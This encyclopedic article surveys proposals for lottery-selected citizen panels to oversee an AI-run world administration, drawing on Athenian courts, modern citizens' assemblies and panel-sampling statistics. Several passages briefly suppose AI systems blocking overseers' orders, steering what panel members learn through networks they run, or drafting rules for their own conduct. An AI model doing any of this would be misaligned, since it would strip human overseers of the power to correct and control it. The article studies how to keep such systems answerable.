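# Randomly selected citizen panels as overseers of an automated world administration

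## What the panels would oversee, and the Athenian and modern models

An automated world administration is a hypothetical world government in which AI systems make and carry out most decisions. One way to keep it answerable would be to give panels of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, the power to review, correct or stop its decisions. The idea borrows from the courts and audits of classical Athens and from citizens' assemblies, the randomly selected panels that governments have convened in growing numbers since the 1980s. Political theorists and reform groups have worked out several parts of the idea, but nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for the whole.

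### A government with nothing outside it

The nearest concept in the literature is the singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes that agency as able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. It need not manage everything directly. According to *Singleton*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, it could allow diverse forms of organisation within itself, and either a world government or an AI system could fill the role. An automated world administration is a singleton in the form of a public authority. It may leave room for regional governments and local rules, but no outside body can overrule it.

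Read literally, Bostrom's definition makes any overseer that can halt the administration an internal threat to its supremacy. The panel therefore has to be part of the highest agency, with the AI systems beneath it. If the AI systems could block the panel's orders, they would be supreme and the panel could only advise.

Even a very bad national government faces some checks from outside its borders. A rival state can shelter its opponents, foreign newspapers can print what the domestic press cannot, some disputes reach courts that the government does not control, and people can sometimes leave. A world administration would face none of these outside checks. It might tolerate a free press and independent courts, but they would be within its jurisdiction.

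Athens itself shows how much it can matter to have places and powers outside a government's control. In 404 BCE an oligarchy known as the Thirty took over the city. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fourth-century BCE work traditionally attributed to Aristotle, records that the Thirty put at least 1,500 people to death and disarmed everyone except 3,000 listed citizens. Exiles gathered at Phyle, beat the force that the Thirty led against them, and won a second battle after occupying Munichia. Pausanias, a Spartan king, then helped bring about a settlement that let anyone uneasy about the restored democracy move to Eleusis, which would have full powers of self-government. Outsiders had also done much of the damage, since a Spartan commander had installed the Thirty and Sparta had sent about 700 troops to support them, but the opposition still had a place to gather and the losing side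 had a place to go.

The settlement offered even the Thirty an amnesty if they submitted accounts of their conduct. *The Idea of Accountable Office in Ancient Greece and Beyond* (2020) treats their rule as a drastic case of unaccountability that was eventually followed by imposed accountability. But the demand for accounts came only after exiles who had gathered at Phyle, outside the Thirty's control, defeated them in battle. This is discouraging for a world administration, because its opponents would have no outside base and its internal checks would have to work without a military victory to support them.

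### Why choose overseers by lot

Sortition means filling a public role by lottery instead of by election or appointment. People chosen this way are called "allotted". Advocates usually give three reasons for sortition.

The simplest argument for random selection is equal chance. *The European Citizens' Assembly* (Berg, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a permanent body chosen by lot in the European Union, argues that a lottery gives people from all walks of life the same odds of serving, whereas elections tend to select from the upper and middle classes.

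A separate argument for random selection is that a large sample will usually resemble the public in age, sex, income and opinion, so its members should see problems much as the public would. Small samples are less dependable. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, a simple lottery for 100 seats will leave it with no member more than a third of the time. Organisers therefore use stratified selection, a lottery with quotas, which makes the panel match the population on a few chosen traits but leaves other traits to chance.

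Random selection also helps prevent capture, in which wealthy and powerful actors bend public decisions to their own advantage. People chosen by lot have no political career to protect, and nobody can groom them for the post in advance. The political theorist Samuel Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022) that preventing capture was historically the main purpose of lotteries. Athenians adopted them largely to stop leaders from systematically promoting themselves and their followers, and late medieval Italian republics used them to keep factions from manipulating elections. Most of these lotteries gave protection against capture even though they drew on a small and unrepresentative pool.

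A panel designed to resemble the public can differ from one designed to resist capture. Bagg points out that a fully representative body typically needs thousands of members, and thousands of people cannot deliberate together. A trial jury resembles the public only loosely, yet it can obstruct a powerful defendant's friends. Berg and colleagues also argue that diverse people deliberating under good conditions judge more wisely than a few people do. But resistance to capture matters most for a body whose job is to check an administration, because even a panel that mirrored humanity perfectly could be useless if the administration controlled what its members thought.

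### How Athens checked its officials

Fourth-century Athens filled nearly all its routine offices by lot and elected only its military commanders and a few other officials. In *Athenian Democracy*, Blackwell (2003) calls the Council of 500 the city's full-time government. Its members, fifty drawn by lot from each of the ten tribes, served for one year. They prepared the agenda of the Assembly, the meeting open to all male citizens, and judged most officials, especially those who handled money.

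The Council was itself subject to the courts. Aristotle says that it once condemned a man named Lysimachus to death, but another citizen rescued him from the executioner, arguing that only a court could put a citizen to death. A court acquitted Lysimachus, and the people then passed a law giving the courts the final decision on the Council's sentences and fines.

Athens checked its officials throughout the year. In each of the year's ten administrative periods, the Assembly voted on whether officials were doing their jobs properly, and ten Council members chosen by lot audited the officials' accounts. At the end of a term, every official had to submit accounts to a separate board, also chosen by lot, which brought the accounts before a court. Officials convicted of embezzlement or bribery paid ten times the sum involved.

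Even if an official had passed this audit, anyone could bring a charge against him during the next three days to an examiner chosen by lot, who sat in the marketplace during market hours. The accuser wrote on a whitened tablet his own name, the official's name, the alleged wrong and the penalty he thought fitting. If the examiner found the charge convincing, a public case went to the magistrates who scheduled trials, and if they accepted it, a jury gave the final verdict. Greek cities of every kind demanded accounts from their officials, according to Fröhlich's entry *officials, Greek, accountability of* (2017); in democracies ordinary citizens could also take officials to court. An overseer that can act only when the government refers a case to it does not give citizens that power.

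The courts' large size helped protect them from corruption. Aristotle approved of the transfer of judicial power from the Council to the people because small bodies are easier to corrupt, by money or influence, than large ones. *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury* (Lanni, 2026) explains that a lottery picked 6,000 potential jurors each year, probably from male volunteers aged 30 and over. By the fourth century, black and white dice determined which of those who turned up on a court day would serve, and lettered counters assigned each juror to a court. He received a staff in that court's colour, so that he would be noticed if he entered a different one. A separate draw assigned presiding magistrates to courts. Nobody could know beforehand which jurors would hear a case, so there was little point in bribing any of them.

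In court, a water clock limited the length of speeches. Jurors then voted with bronze ballots whose shape they could hide in their hands, and the defendant won if the vote was tied.

| Body | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Male citizens, later fourth century BCE | about 30,000 | Hansen's estimate |
| Annual pool of jurors | 6,000 | Lanni |
| Council | 500 | Aristotle |
| Court for a private case | 201, or 401 for larger sums | Aristotle |
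| Court for a public case | usually 500 or 501; 1,000, 1,500 or even 2,501 for important ones | Aristotle, Lanni |
| Board auditing accounts at the end of office | 10, with 10 assistants | Aristotle |

The size of the citizen body is uncertain. The figure of 30,000 comes from the historian Mogens Hansen, and Sing (2021) also uses it in *The Rates of Jury Pay and Assembly Pay in Fourth-Century Athens*. One ancient count gives 21,000. If Hansen is right, and about 60 percent of citizens were 30 or older, as Sing's age estimates imply, the jury pool included roughly a third of the men old enough to serve.

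Jury service in Athens took a lot of time. Hansen estimates, as Lanni reports, that the courts needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors on each of 175 to 225 days a year. That comes to about 260,000 to 450,000 days of service a year, or 44 to 75 days for each member of the pool.

The Athenian model has flaws that a modern designer would inherit or have to repair. Women, resident foreigners and slaves were excluded from the lottery. Akrigg (2019), in *Population Size 2*, collects modern estimates of the number of slaves alone, which range from about 20,000 to 115,000. Because service was voluntary, the lottery did not guarantee a cross-section even of citizens. Sing argues that juries gradually became less diverse as pay stood still and busier men stayed away. Jurors also never had to account for their verdicts, even though the orator Aeschines, quoted in *Dangerous Counsel*, a study of accountability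 in ancient Greece, told a jury in 330 BCE that nothing in the city was exempt from audit, investigation and examination. Lanni thinks that the crowd of bystanders at trials partly made up for this lack of accountability.

Athenian accountability also depended on officials having a fixed term and property to lose. An AI system may have no end of term to prompt an audit of its accounts, and a tenfold fine would not deter it. Panels overseeing an automated administration would need some other trigger for review, such as a fixed date or a resident's complaint, and their orders would have to apply to the decision itself or to the system's authority to make further decisions.

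### How a citizens' assembly runs

Modern panels are smaller and slower than the Athenian ones, and their members talk more. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual from DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, defines one as a group of people, selected by lottery and broadly representative of a community, who spend significant time learning and deliberating to form collective recommendations. Some places call it a citizens' jury, panel or council.

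Before the members meet, a government or other sponsor chooses the issue and sets the budget and timeline. Berg and colleagues describe the two-stage lottery that follows. Organisers invite randomly chosen people, then draw the final group from those who accept, with quotas for traits such as gender, age, region, education and income. People have an equal chance of being invited but not of being selected, because most do not reply. When British Columbia recruited an assembly on electoral reform in 2004, it sent 23,034 letters and 1,715 people volunteered, about 7 percent. Quotas can correct the share of young people or rural residents, but they cannot correct for differences between volunteers and everyone else that the quotas do not cover.

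Members next go through a learning phase, in which experts and interested groups present evidence and answer their questions. They then deliberate, alternating between small groups guided by facilitators and sessions of the whole assembly, and look for proposals that most of them can support. The European Union's citizens' panels of 2021–2022 spent about six days on the whole process. Finally, the assembly gives its recommendations to the sponsor, who can usually reject them.

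A modern assembly depends on a secretariat, the staff who organise it, brief it and draft its texts. Staff mattered far less in an Athenian court, where two opponents made their own timed speeches.

### Making law, advising and overseeing

Reformers have proposed randomly selected bodies for three jobs, which debates about sortition often confuse. Some want a randomly selected legislature to write and pass general rules, either alone or alongside an elected chamber. Most existing citizens' assemblies make recommendations and leave the decision to someone else. DemocracyNext wants randomly selected citizens to shape how AI is developed and deployed, but that is AI policy and leaves open who would check a government run by AI systems.

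Overseeing means judging what officials have already done or decided. Bagg proposes citizen oversight juries, short-lived panels that each hear both sides of one specific charge. Jurors would ask whether a government decision resulted from capture, and if they found that it had, the decision would be overturned or sent for further review. Bagg prefers this narrow task to legislating because it gives staff and experts fewer chances to steer the panel. *Constituency juries* describes a related scheme, in which elected representatives would regularly account for their actions to randomly selected constituents with the power to sanction them.

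Evidence about how well panels do one job is a poor guide to how well they would do another. An assembly's sensible advice on climate policy doesn't show whether its members could settle a contested accusation, or whether the government would obey their decision.

An invented case helps to keep the jobs apart. Suppose that the world administration cuts a farming basin's water by 20 percent, and that residents complain that the cut unlawfully favours an industrial zone. A law-making panel would write the rules for dividing water between farms and factories. An advisory panel would suggest how to apply them in a drought. An overseeing panel would take the rules as they stand and decide whether this cut broke them. Its review would take five steps:

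1. Draw: a lottery selects the panel, and neither the administration nor the residents can choose who sits on it.
2. Question: somebody turns the complaint into a question that the panel can answer. "Did the cut give the industrial zone a priority that the law forbids?" and "Was the cut reasonable?" could easily get different answers.
3. Evidence: the residents and the administration present their cases. The panel needs river measurements, demand forecasts and a record of how the AI systems arrived at 20 percent, and the administration would probably hold most of these.
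4. Judgement: the members weigh the two cases and vote.
5. Order: the panel lets the cut stand, sends it back for a new decision or cancels it. If it cancels the cut, the administration has to release the water.

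## Proposals to put allotted citizens over global institutions and AI

One published proposal concerns a world government run by people. The more recent ones concern AI but leave existing states in place. None covers all five steps in handling the farming basin's complaint, and critics have found several weak points.

### World bodies run by lot

In the 1980s the philosopher John Burnheim proposed replacing the state with demarchy, a system of separate authorities, some of them worldwide, that would each manage one function, such as transport or fisheries. Ordinary people chosen by lot would run each authority. The lottery would draw from volunteers and select a group that resembled the people affected by the authority's decisions.

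In *Is demarchy possible?*, a chapter of his 1985 book on the idea, Burnheim rejects tests of competence for committee members. He argues that tests would favour people with formal qualifications, and that a committee that mostly adjudicates and supervises needs only a few able members. To stop officials from dominating the members, he would split the bureaucracy into many small ones and contract most of the work out to competing firms. A designer who starts with a single automated administration cannot do this, except perhaps by dividing it into separate AI systems that compete with or check one another.

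Burnheim thinks accountability may be the central objection. Members cannot serve again, so they could do what they liked within the criminal law. His first reply is that a bad decision would hurt the members as much as anyone, since they are a fair sample of the people affected. That works for a panel from the farming basin, because its members' own fields would go dry, but not for a panel from the whole world, which would probably include nobody who farms there. He also relies on public opinion, higher bodies that control the funds, and angry citizens volunteering for the next draw.

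Burnheim expected governments to hand over one troublesome responsibility after another while believing that they kept final authority. But "an authority that is only an ultimate authority is powerless", he wrote, because by the time it can step in, decisions are too hard to reverse and it has lost the ability to work out alternatives. He welcomed this as a way to strip the state of real power. It is a serious problem for a panel overseeing an automated administration, because the panel would have final authority while the AI systems did all the daily work.

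A scheme by a writer called León, summarised in van der Ven's undated web page *Lottocracy*, comes closest to a world government. A computer would pick about a thousand governors at random from all the people on Earth aged around 45. They would train for two months and govern for ten. Service would be compulsory, because León distrusted anyone eager to govern. Two or three governors would start and two or three would leave each day, which would make it hard to build a faction.

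The governors would never meet, because León wanted to prevent speeches, deals and secrecy. Each would work from a separate research centre, vote electronically and have the right to demand advice from any scientist. León also ruled out a permanent chair, and a computer would appoint a member to put the agenda in order. The drawback is that everything the governors learned from one another would pass through one network. If AI systems ran that network, they could influence what each of the thousand governors believed the others thought.

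León's governors would make decisions themselves, and no one would oversee them. Van der Ven's summary leaves open who would carry out those decisions and what would happen if a country refused to comply.

### Randomly chosen voters over international organisations

In *Making International Organizations More Democratic* (2005), the economists Alois Stutzer and Bruno Frey argue that bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations escape control by the citizens they claim to represent. They propose giving every citizen of the member states a potential right to vote on each organisation's affairs. Because a referendum among a billion people would be barely manageable, a lottery would choose which citizens could actually vote.

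This would create a small electorate, not an assembly. Stutzer and Frey do not say how many voters there should be, and nothing in the scheme requires them to meet. The voters would have three powers:

- **Initiative:** if enough of them signed a proposal to change the organisation's ground rules, the organisation would have to hold a vote on it, and the result would be binding.
- **Referendum:** fundamental changes to the rules, or extensions of international agreements, would need the voters' approval whoever proposed them.
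- **Recall:** enough signatures would force a vote on dismissing the organisation's top officials. Stutzer and Frey give this lower priority, and they would leave the appointment of officials as it is.

The initiative and the recall let voters act without waiting for the management to consult them, which few of the later proposals allow. How often they would act depends on the number of signatures required. A low threshold would keep managers in constant uncertainty and make them think only of the short term, while a high one would let them ignore the voters. Stutzer and Frey would accept a high threshold for recall where precise rules already bind the managers, but they want a stronger threat where managers largely decide for themselves. By that reasoning, an automated administration with wide discretion would need a low threshold.

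The scheme leaves several other choices open. Each citizen could have the same chance of selection, which favours populous countries, or each country could have the same number of voters, which protects small ones. Seats could also follow financial contributions, as votes do at the World Bank. Short terms would bring in more people, while long terms would give voters time to learn. Publishing the voters' names would let other citizens talk to them but would also show pressure groups whom to approach. Stutzer and Frey lean towards publication because national governments would run the lottery and know the names anyway. A world administration that ran its own lottery would know them too, whereas in Athens nobody knew who would judge a trial until the day it was held.

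Stutzer and Frey use the United Nations as an example. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its important decisions, including changes to the Council itself. Under the scheme, citizens could collect signatures for, say, a rotating Council that decides by qualified majority. If a majority of the selected voters and a majority of countries approved, the amendment would bind the UN. But the UN would first have to add this right of initiative to its rules, and the governments with a veto have no reason to allow it. Stutzer and Frey predict that decision-makers in international organisations and national governments will reject the plan.

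They also reply to several objections. They concede that officials will always know more than randomly chosen citizens, but argue that officials also know more than professional politicians and that voters need to grasp only the fundamental issues. They cite Swiss evidence that public finances are in better order where citizens have stronger rights to vote on issues. But in Switzerland whole populations vote on places they know well, so the finding is weak evidence of how a scattered sample would vote on the UN Charter.

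A harder objection is that governments of countries without free elections could tamper with the list of eligible citizens or tell the chosen ones how to vote. Stutzer and Frey answer that this would be no worse than the present system, in which those governments appoint the delegates, and that outsiders could probably check the lottery. Both answers depend on the organisation being one of many, which a world administration would not be.

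Stutzer and Frey reject world government. They argue that it would be wasteful, that its leaders would hold unprecedented power, and that dissenters could not leave. They propose allotted voters as an alternative, and do not suggest that such voters would make a world government safe.

The best-developed criticism of Frey's use of lotteries came twelve years later and addressed a different proposal, to choose members of parliament, ministers and even presidents by lot. Dimitrova and Steunenberg (2017), in *Pitfalls on the Road to Frey's Democracy of the Future*, doubt that people chosen this way would have the skills or commitment for office. They accept that a lottery might narrow the gap between elites and the public, but they worry most about the people who are not chosen. An equal chance of selection is harder to understand than one person, one vote, and people who are never selected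 may conclude that politics has shut them out.

This objection is weaker against the earlier plan, since citizens have no vote in the World Bank today and would lose nothing if a lottery gave some of them one. It is stronger against a world administration that replaced elected governments, because people would give up their vote for a tiny chance of serving.

Dimitrova and Steunenberg also criticise referendums because a yes-or-no vote leaves no room for a third option and can polarise the public. They would require deliberation before the vote and let only those who took part in it vote. Stutzer and Frey's scheme could easily adopt that rule, which would make its electorate much more like a citizens' assembly.

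### Assemblies to set limits for AI

The proposals that deal with AI mostly have allotted citizens set general limits. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has contributed to several of them. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) suggest a global assembly that would agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would turn these into policies for their own countries or regions.

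The UN would commission the process, and groups of stakeholders, including leaders in AI, would design and run it. Former members of citizens' assemblies would join the governing body, with a balance between the Global North and South. The plan doesn't settle how many people would serve or whether their conclusions would be binding. It also lets leaders in AI help design the assembly that would set limits on their work.

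Landemore has also suggested that an assembly of allotted citizens from all over the world replace OpenAI's appointed board or sit alongside it. She and Rich Wilson recall the suggestion in *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, an article for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. Replacing the board would give the assembly direct authority over executives, which an advisory assembly lacks, but only at that company.

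*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* (Vergne, 2025) divides the work among several panels. Separate juries would deal with safety, the economic transition, rights and justice, and the global commons, and a "meta-jury" would settle conflicts between them. An open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Jurors could use open-source AI assistants to translate evidence, look for counter-arguments and simulate the effects of a decision.

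A world administration would make too many decisions for any single panel, so some division of this kind looks unavoidable. It would lead to disputes over which jury should hear a case. The farming basin's complaint, for example, is about both rights and a shared resource. Vergne does not say which population the jurors would come from or what would happen if an AI developer ignored them.

In *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, One Project, a group that promotes economic democracy, proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would set AI's goals and red lines and decide how to share the wealth it produces. A technical body of experts, accountable to the assemblies, would turn those decisions into enforceable standards. Cities and states would have their own assemblies for local questions.

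GAIA would have little enforcement power of its own and would rely mostly on governments, which would use control of advanced chips, regulation, taxes and conditions on subsidies. The public would also hold governing shares in large AI companies, which would give it some power inside them. One Project argues that the plan can work without China as long as the democracies that control the chip supply cooperate, although its reach would then be only partly global.

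The split between goals and implementation also limits what the citizens could oversee. One Project compares the assembly to the US Congress, which does not approve individual military missions. Such an assembly could forbid unfair allocations of water, but the experts would decide whether a particular allocation was unfair. One Project calls the experts accountable but does not explain how an assembly could find out that they had misread its instructions, or remove them if they had.

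*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to setting values and acceptable levels of risk in advance, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It argues that they are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to dangerous information. For emergencies, an assembly could set limits on official action beforehand. This division of labour would suit an automated administration, though a judgement made afterwards comes too late if the harm cannot be undone.

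*Harnessing AI* describes another plan, a global assembly on AI that would choose only 5 percent of its delegates by random sample. Citizens would directly elect another 20 percent. The allotted delegates could speak for the public, but with so few seats they would rarely decide a vote.

DemocracyNext is sceptical of a global citizens' assembly on AI, arguing that no global public authority has the power to enforce its conclusions. It would build up local and regional assemblies instead. It also notes that an earlier global assembly on climate issued a declaration that included seven one-sentence statements, so general that DemocracyNext finds it hard to name any concrete effect. An automated world administration could enforce decisions, but the problem would then be making the administration obey. Vague statements would still be a problem, because an AI system told to act fairly and sustainably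 could justify almost any division of the water.

### A draft constitution for an AI regulator

The most detailed and most obscure design is an anonymous draft constitution for AIRA, the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority. It dates from about 2023, cites one of Landemore's Yale lectures and reads like student work. The regulator would have a legislature, an executive and a way of settling disputes, but only the legislature would consist of allotted citizens.

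The legislature would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries. For each country, organisers would pick six points at random from a map of population density, then send a team to recruit one person near each point. Members would meet in person seven hours a day for two weeks, receive a UN-level salary, and then be replaced by a new group. They would write rules for AI companies and pass them by a two-thirds vote.

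AIRA defends the size of the assembly with the statistical rule of thumb that 1,067 people are enough to represent any large population within a margin of error of 3 percentage points. That rule applies to a simple random sample, but the assembly would take six people from every country. China and India, with about a third of humanity, would together have 12 seats, or 1 percent. The drafters chose equal numbers so that the largest countries would not dominate, but they cannot also claim the accuracy of a random sample of the world.

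A 25-member Governance Committee would enforce the rules. Its members would need expertise, so the assembly would confirm nominees by a two-thirds vote instead of drawing lots; the draft doesn't say who would nominate them. The committee could declare companies compliant or fine them. Repeated violations would go to international arbitration, in which each side picks one arbitrator and those two pick a third. According to the draft, 172 countries recognise such awards, so a company's assets in any of them would be at risk. But the awards would bind only companies that had agreed to AIRA's jurisdiction. The drafters hope that companies will join to win their customers' trust.

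The two-week term creates another weakness. Each group would start almost from nothing, and the draft relies partly on the experts, who stay on, for continuity. Companies, universities and research institutions would nominate these experts, so some would owe their place to the companies under discussion. The experts could not vote, but only they would remember the previous session. The draft has stronger safeguards for facilitators. Organisers would draw them at random from a pool of screened professionals, and the members could replace them by a simple majority.

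### A consultation in three tiers

By 2026 Landemore thought a global assembly might take too long to organise. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published that August, Landemore proposed starting with a quick consultation and improving it as time allowed.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would condense the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, with separate results for regions that disagree. In the second tier, people around the world would discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global citizens' assembly, convened by the UN, that could ratify,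 amend or replace the earlier text.

Random selection matters mainly in the third tier. The first tier would gather views from chatbot users, who Landemore admits may not represent humanity. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that 25 leading AI models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries and tended to compress moral differences. If such models summarised the public's wishes, the summaries could reflect the models' values instead. Landemore suggests using several models in dialogue to create a record of their disagreements, but she notes that a few companies would still control them all. The conflict of interest would be even greater in an automated administration, because the AI systems would draft the rules for their own conduct.

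The resulting constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners invoke. A country that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable arrangements for computing power and chips. Other countries would have to be willing and able to impose these penalties.

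### A witness between rivals

A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, gave a citizens' assembly quite a different purpose. They start from the race to build more powerful AI, in which neither the leading companies nor the US and Chinese governments want to slow down first. Landemore and Tang think this race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so only a higher power can stop them.

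In that parable, from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. All of them prefer the stag, and a hunter settles for the hare only out of fear that someone else will leave first. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare for the temporary lead that a company or country gains by racing ahead.

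Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Both prefer the shared slowdown, but a rival that expects the other to slow down with probability *p* gains 4*p* on average by slowing down and 3 by racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 75 percent. If there are ten other rivals and the slowdown fails when any one of them races, a little doubt about each is enough to make racing the better choice, because the rival would need to trust each of them at about 97 percent, assuming that they decide independently.

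Landemore and Tang therefore want assurance instead of coercion. Each side needs a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness everyone trusts. Leading laboratories had just pledged to admit outside evaluators, but evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments.

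The argument works only if the race is a stag hunt. If racing against a rival who has slowed down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A government that expects the winner to gain a lasting military advantage may well value it that highly. A trustworthy witness would then make matters worse by confirming that the rival had slowed down and that the government could gain this advantage. Landemore and Tang reply in effect that the payoff cannot be that high, because an unsafe lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. The rivals would have to share this judgement about the danger of AI.

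Landemore and Tang say that slowing and controlling frontier AI does not require a single world power. If they are right, the case for a world administration weakens. Their assembly would help rival powers trust one another, but a world administration has no rivals. A panel inside one could still act as a witness, but it would be reassuring the administration's subjects, who, unlike rival states, could not respond to bad news by withdrawing their cooperation.

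### How the proposals compare

These schemes would give the residents of the farming basin very different help. An authority of Burnheim's kind could reverse the cut, because it would have made the cut itself. Stutzer and Frey's voters could dismiss the official responsible or rewrite the organisation's basic rules, but they could not restore the water directly. GAIA's assemblies could tighten the general rules for next time. None of the proposals lets residents bring an individual decision before a global panel that can cancel it, which is roughly the power Bagg would give his citizen oversight juries.

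| Proposal | Who serves | What they could do | Over whom | Part of the full design supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnheim | Volunteers who resemble the people affected | Run one public function | Staff and contractors | Panels with real power over a limited subject |
| León, in van der Ven's summary | About 1,000 conscripts aged around 45 | Govern for a year | The whole world | A worldwide draw |
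| Stutzer and Frey | Citizens of member states | Start votes, change basic rules, dismiss managers | International organisations | Power to act without an invitation |
| Landemore and colleagues | A global assembly and local ones | Set boundaries and rights | AI developers | Division between global and local panels |
| Vergne | Several juries and a meta-jury | Review AI by subject | Advanced AI | Division of work and a public record |
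| One Project | Assemblies at several levels | Set goals and red lines | AI companies and a technical body | Separation of goals from implementation |
| AIRA | Six people per country for two weeks | Pass rules, confirm the executive | Companies that consent | Detailed procedure and penalties |
| Landemore's three tiers | Chatbot users, then citizens' assemblies | Write a non-binding constitution | AI companies and governments | Mass consultation before a panel decides |
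| Landemore and Tang | An assembly representing humanity's diversity | Act as a credible witness | Rival laboratories and states | Independence from the bodies it watches |

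## Drawing a panel from the whole world

In a textbook lottery, an organiser picks names at random from a complete list of people, and everyone picked serves. This shows the best that a panel of a given size could do. In practice, organisers start from an imperfect register, most of the people they invite never volunteer, and stratified selection then changes the makeup of the group that remains. Each stage can change who judges the farming basin's complaint.

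### What a larger panel buys

Suppose everyone on Earth has the same chance of a seat and nobody declines. If a group makes up a share *g* of humanity, the chance that a panel of *n* people includes none of its members is (1 − *g*)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people, that chance is 37 percent with a panel of 100 and about 1 in 23,000 with a panel of 1,000.

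Smaller groups would need far larger panels to be reliably represented. A panel of 1,000 drawn evenly from the world's population would include no one from a country of 8 million people about 37 percent of the time, and no one from a farming basin of one million nearly 90 percent of the time. Such a panel will therefore rarely include the people a local decision affects, so they would have to come before it as a party to the case.

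A larger panel is also less likely to give a minority faction a majority by chance. If 40 percent of humanity would back the administration regardless of the evidence, its supporters would win a majority of 101 seats about 2 percent of the time. With 501 seats, they would do so about 3 times in a million. A 2 percent risk may be tolerable for one major case a year, but if panels of 101 heard 1,000 such cases, the faction would control about 20 of them by chance. Panels of 501 would almost remove that risk, but they would cost roughly five times as much, and their members could not all talk to one another. Athenian juries of that size listened and voted without deliberating.

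### A lottery without a register

Nobody keeps a register of the world's people, so a global draw would have to start from local records or from maps. German organisers face a smaller version of the problem because municipalities hold the population registers. They first pick a set of municipalities and then invite residents of each. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares ways of picking the municipalities, using data from Germany's national assembly on nutrition. The same two-step method would give everyone in the world an equal chance of an invitation if each district's chance of selection were proportional to its population and every selected district received the same number of invitations.

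Ireland recruited its Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 without a list of names. The polling company RED C picked small districts from the census. Its interviewers started at a random address in each district, called at every *n*th house and used a random procedure to choose one person in the household. AIRA's draft and the Global Assembly of 2021 also started from places rather than names.

Door-to-door recruitment still depends on an accurate census. If the census missed half the people in a district, everyone there would have half the normal chance of an invitation. If the panel were drawn from a list of names instead, people missing from the list would have no chance at all.

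Two proposals would avoid a central register. *Federated Assemblies* (2024) suggests that a global assembly could grow out of assemblies for countries, regions and global issues. But if a government packed its national assembly with loyalists, they would pass into the global one. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) would not require official identity papers. People would each receive one anonymous digital token at in-person events, and organisers would draw juries from the published list of tokens. Anyone who could not or would not attend would have no chance of serving. Only the holder would know that a drawn token was theirs, so organisers could not apply quotas until the holders came forward and described themselves.

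### Who says yes

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates to invitations at 2 to 5 percent. Organisers can make up for a low response rate by sending more letters, but this alone doesn't correct the imbalance that arises when some groups accept more often than others.

Let a group be a share *g* of the population and accept at rate *a*, while everyone else accepts at rate *b*. The group's share of the volunteers, and of a panel drawn evenly from them, is

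*ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

If a fifth of people accept invitations at a rate of 2 percent and the rest at 5 percent, that fifth makes up 0.004 / 0.044, or about 9 percent, of the panel. This is less than half its share of the population, even if everyone involved acts honestly.

Quotas can restore those seats if organisers know who belongs to the group. In *Mini-Public Selection*, Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023) give the example of a 100-member climate assembly in a place where 18 percent of people are not very concerned about climate change. If only 5 percent of volunteers feel the same way, a simple lottery would seat about five of them. A quota of 16 to 20 seats brings their share of the panel close to their share of the population, but it also gives each of them a much better chance of selection than the other volunteers.

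Trust in the administration is much harder to correct for. Suppose that 60 percent of humanity distrusts it, and that 2 percent of distrustful people accept an invitation to serve, compared with 5 percent of trusting people. Under the formula, the distrustful majority gets only 37.5 percent of the seats. A larger panel would make matters worse, because it would match the skewed pool of volunteers more closely. Quotas for age, sex and region would not help much either. A quota can guarantee seats for young women, but if trusting young women volunteer more readily than distrustful ones, they will take most of those seats.

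In 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up the Good Council, an Austrian citizens' assembly on wealth inequality that also decided how to give away 25 million euros of her money. Organisers invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents and used a modern selection algorithm to choose 50 members. In *The Good Council* (2025), Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues surveyed the participants, the volunteers who were not selected and a separate sample of the population, which let them distinguish the effects of taking part from existing differences. The panel matched the population well on demographic traits, but the people willing to take part were already more politically engaged than the public and more in favour of redistribution.

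Other studies have found similar gaps. In *Reconsidering Diversity*, Talukder and Paulis report that panel members in Luxembourg, the UK and Poland were more interested in politics than the public, whatever their social background, and that politically engaged people held distinct views on the topics under discussion. In *Representative Personalities?*, another Austrian field experiment, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) found that under standard invitation rules participants were unrepresentative in their locus of control, the extent to which people believe they control what happens to them. These traits are closely related to trust in government. An invitation from an administration run by AI systems would probably not appeal equally to people who trusted it and people who feared it.

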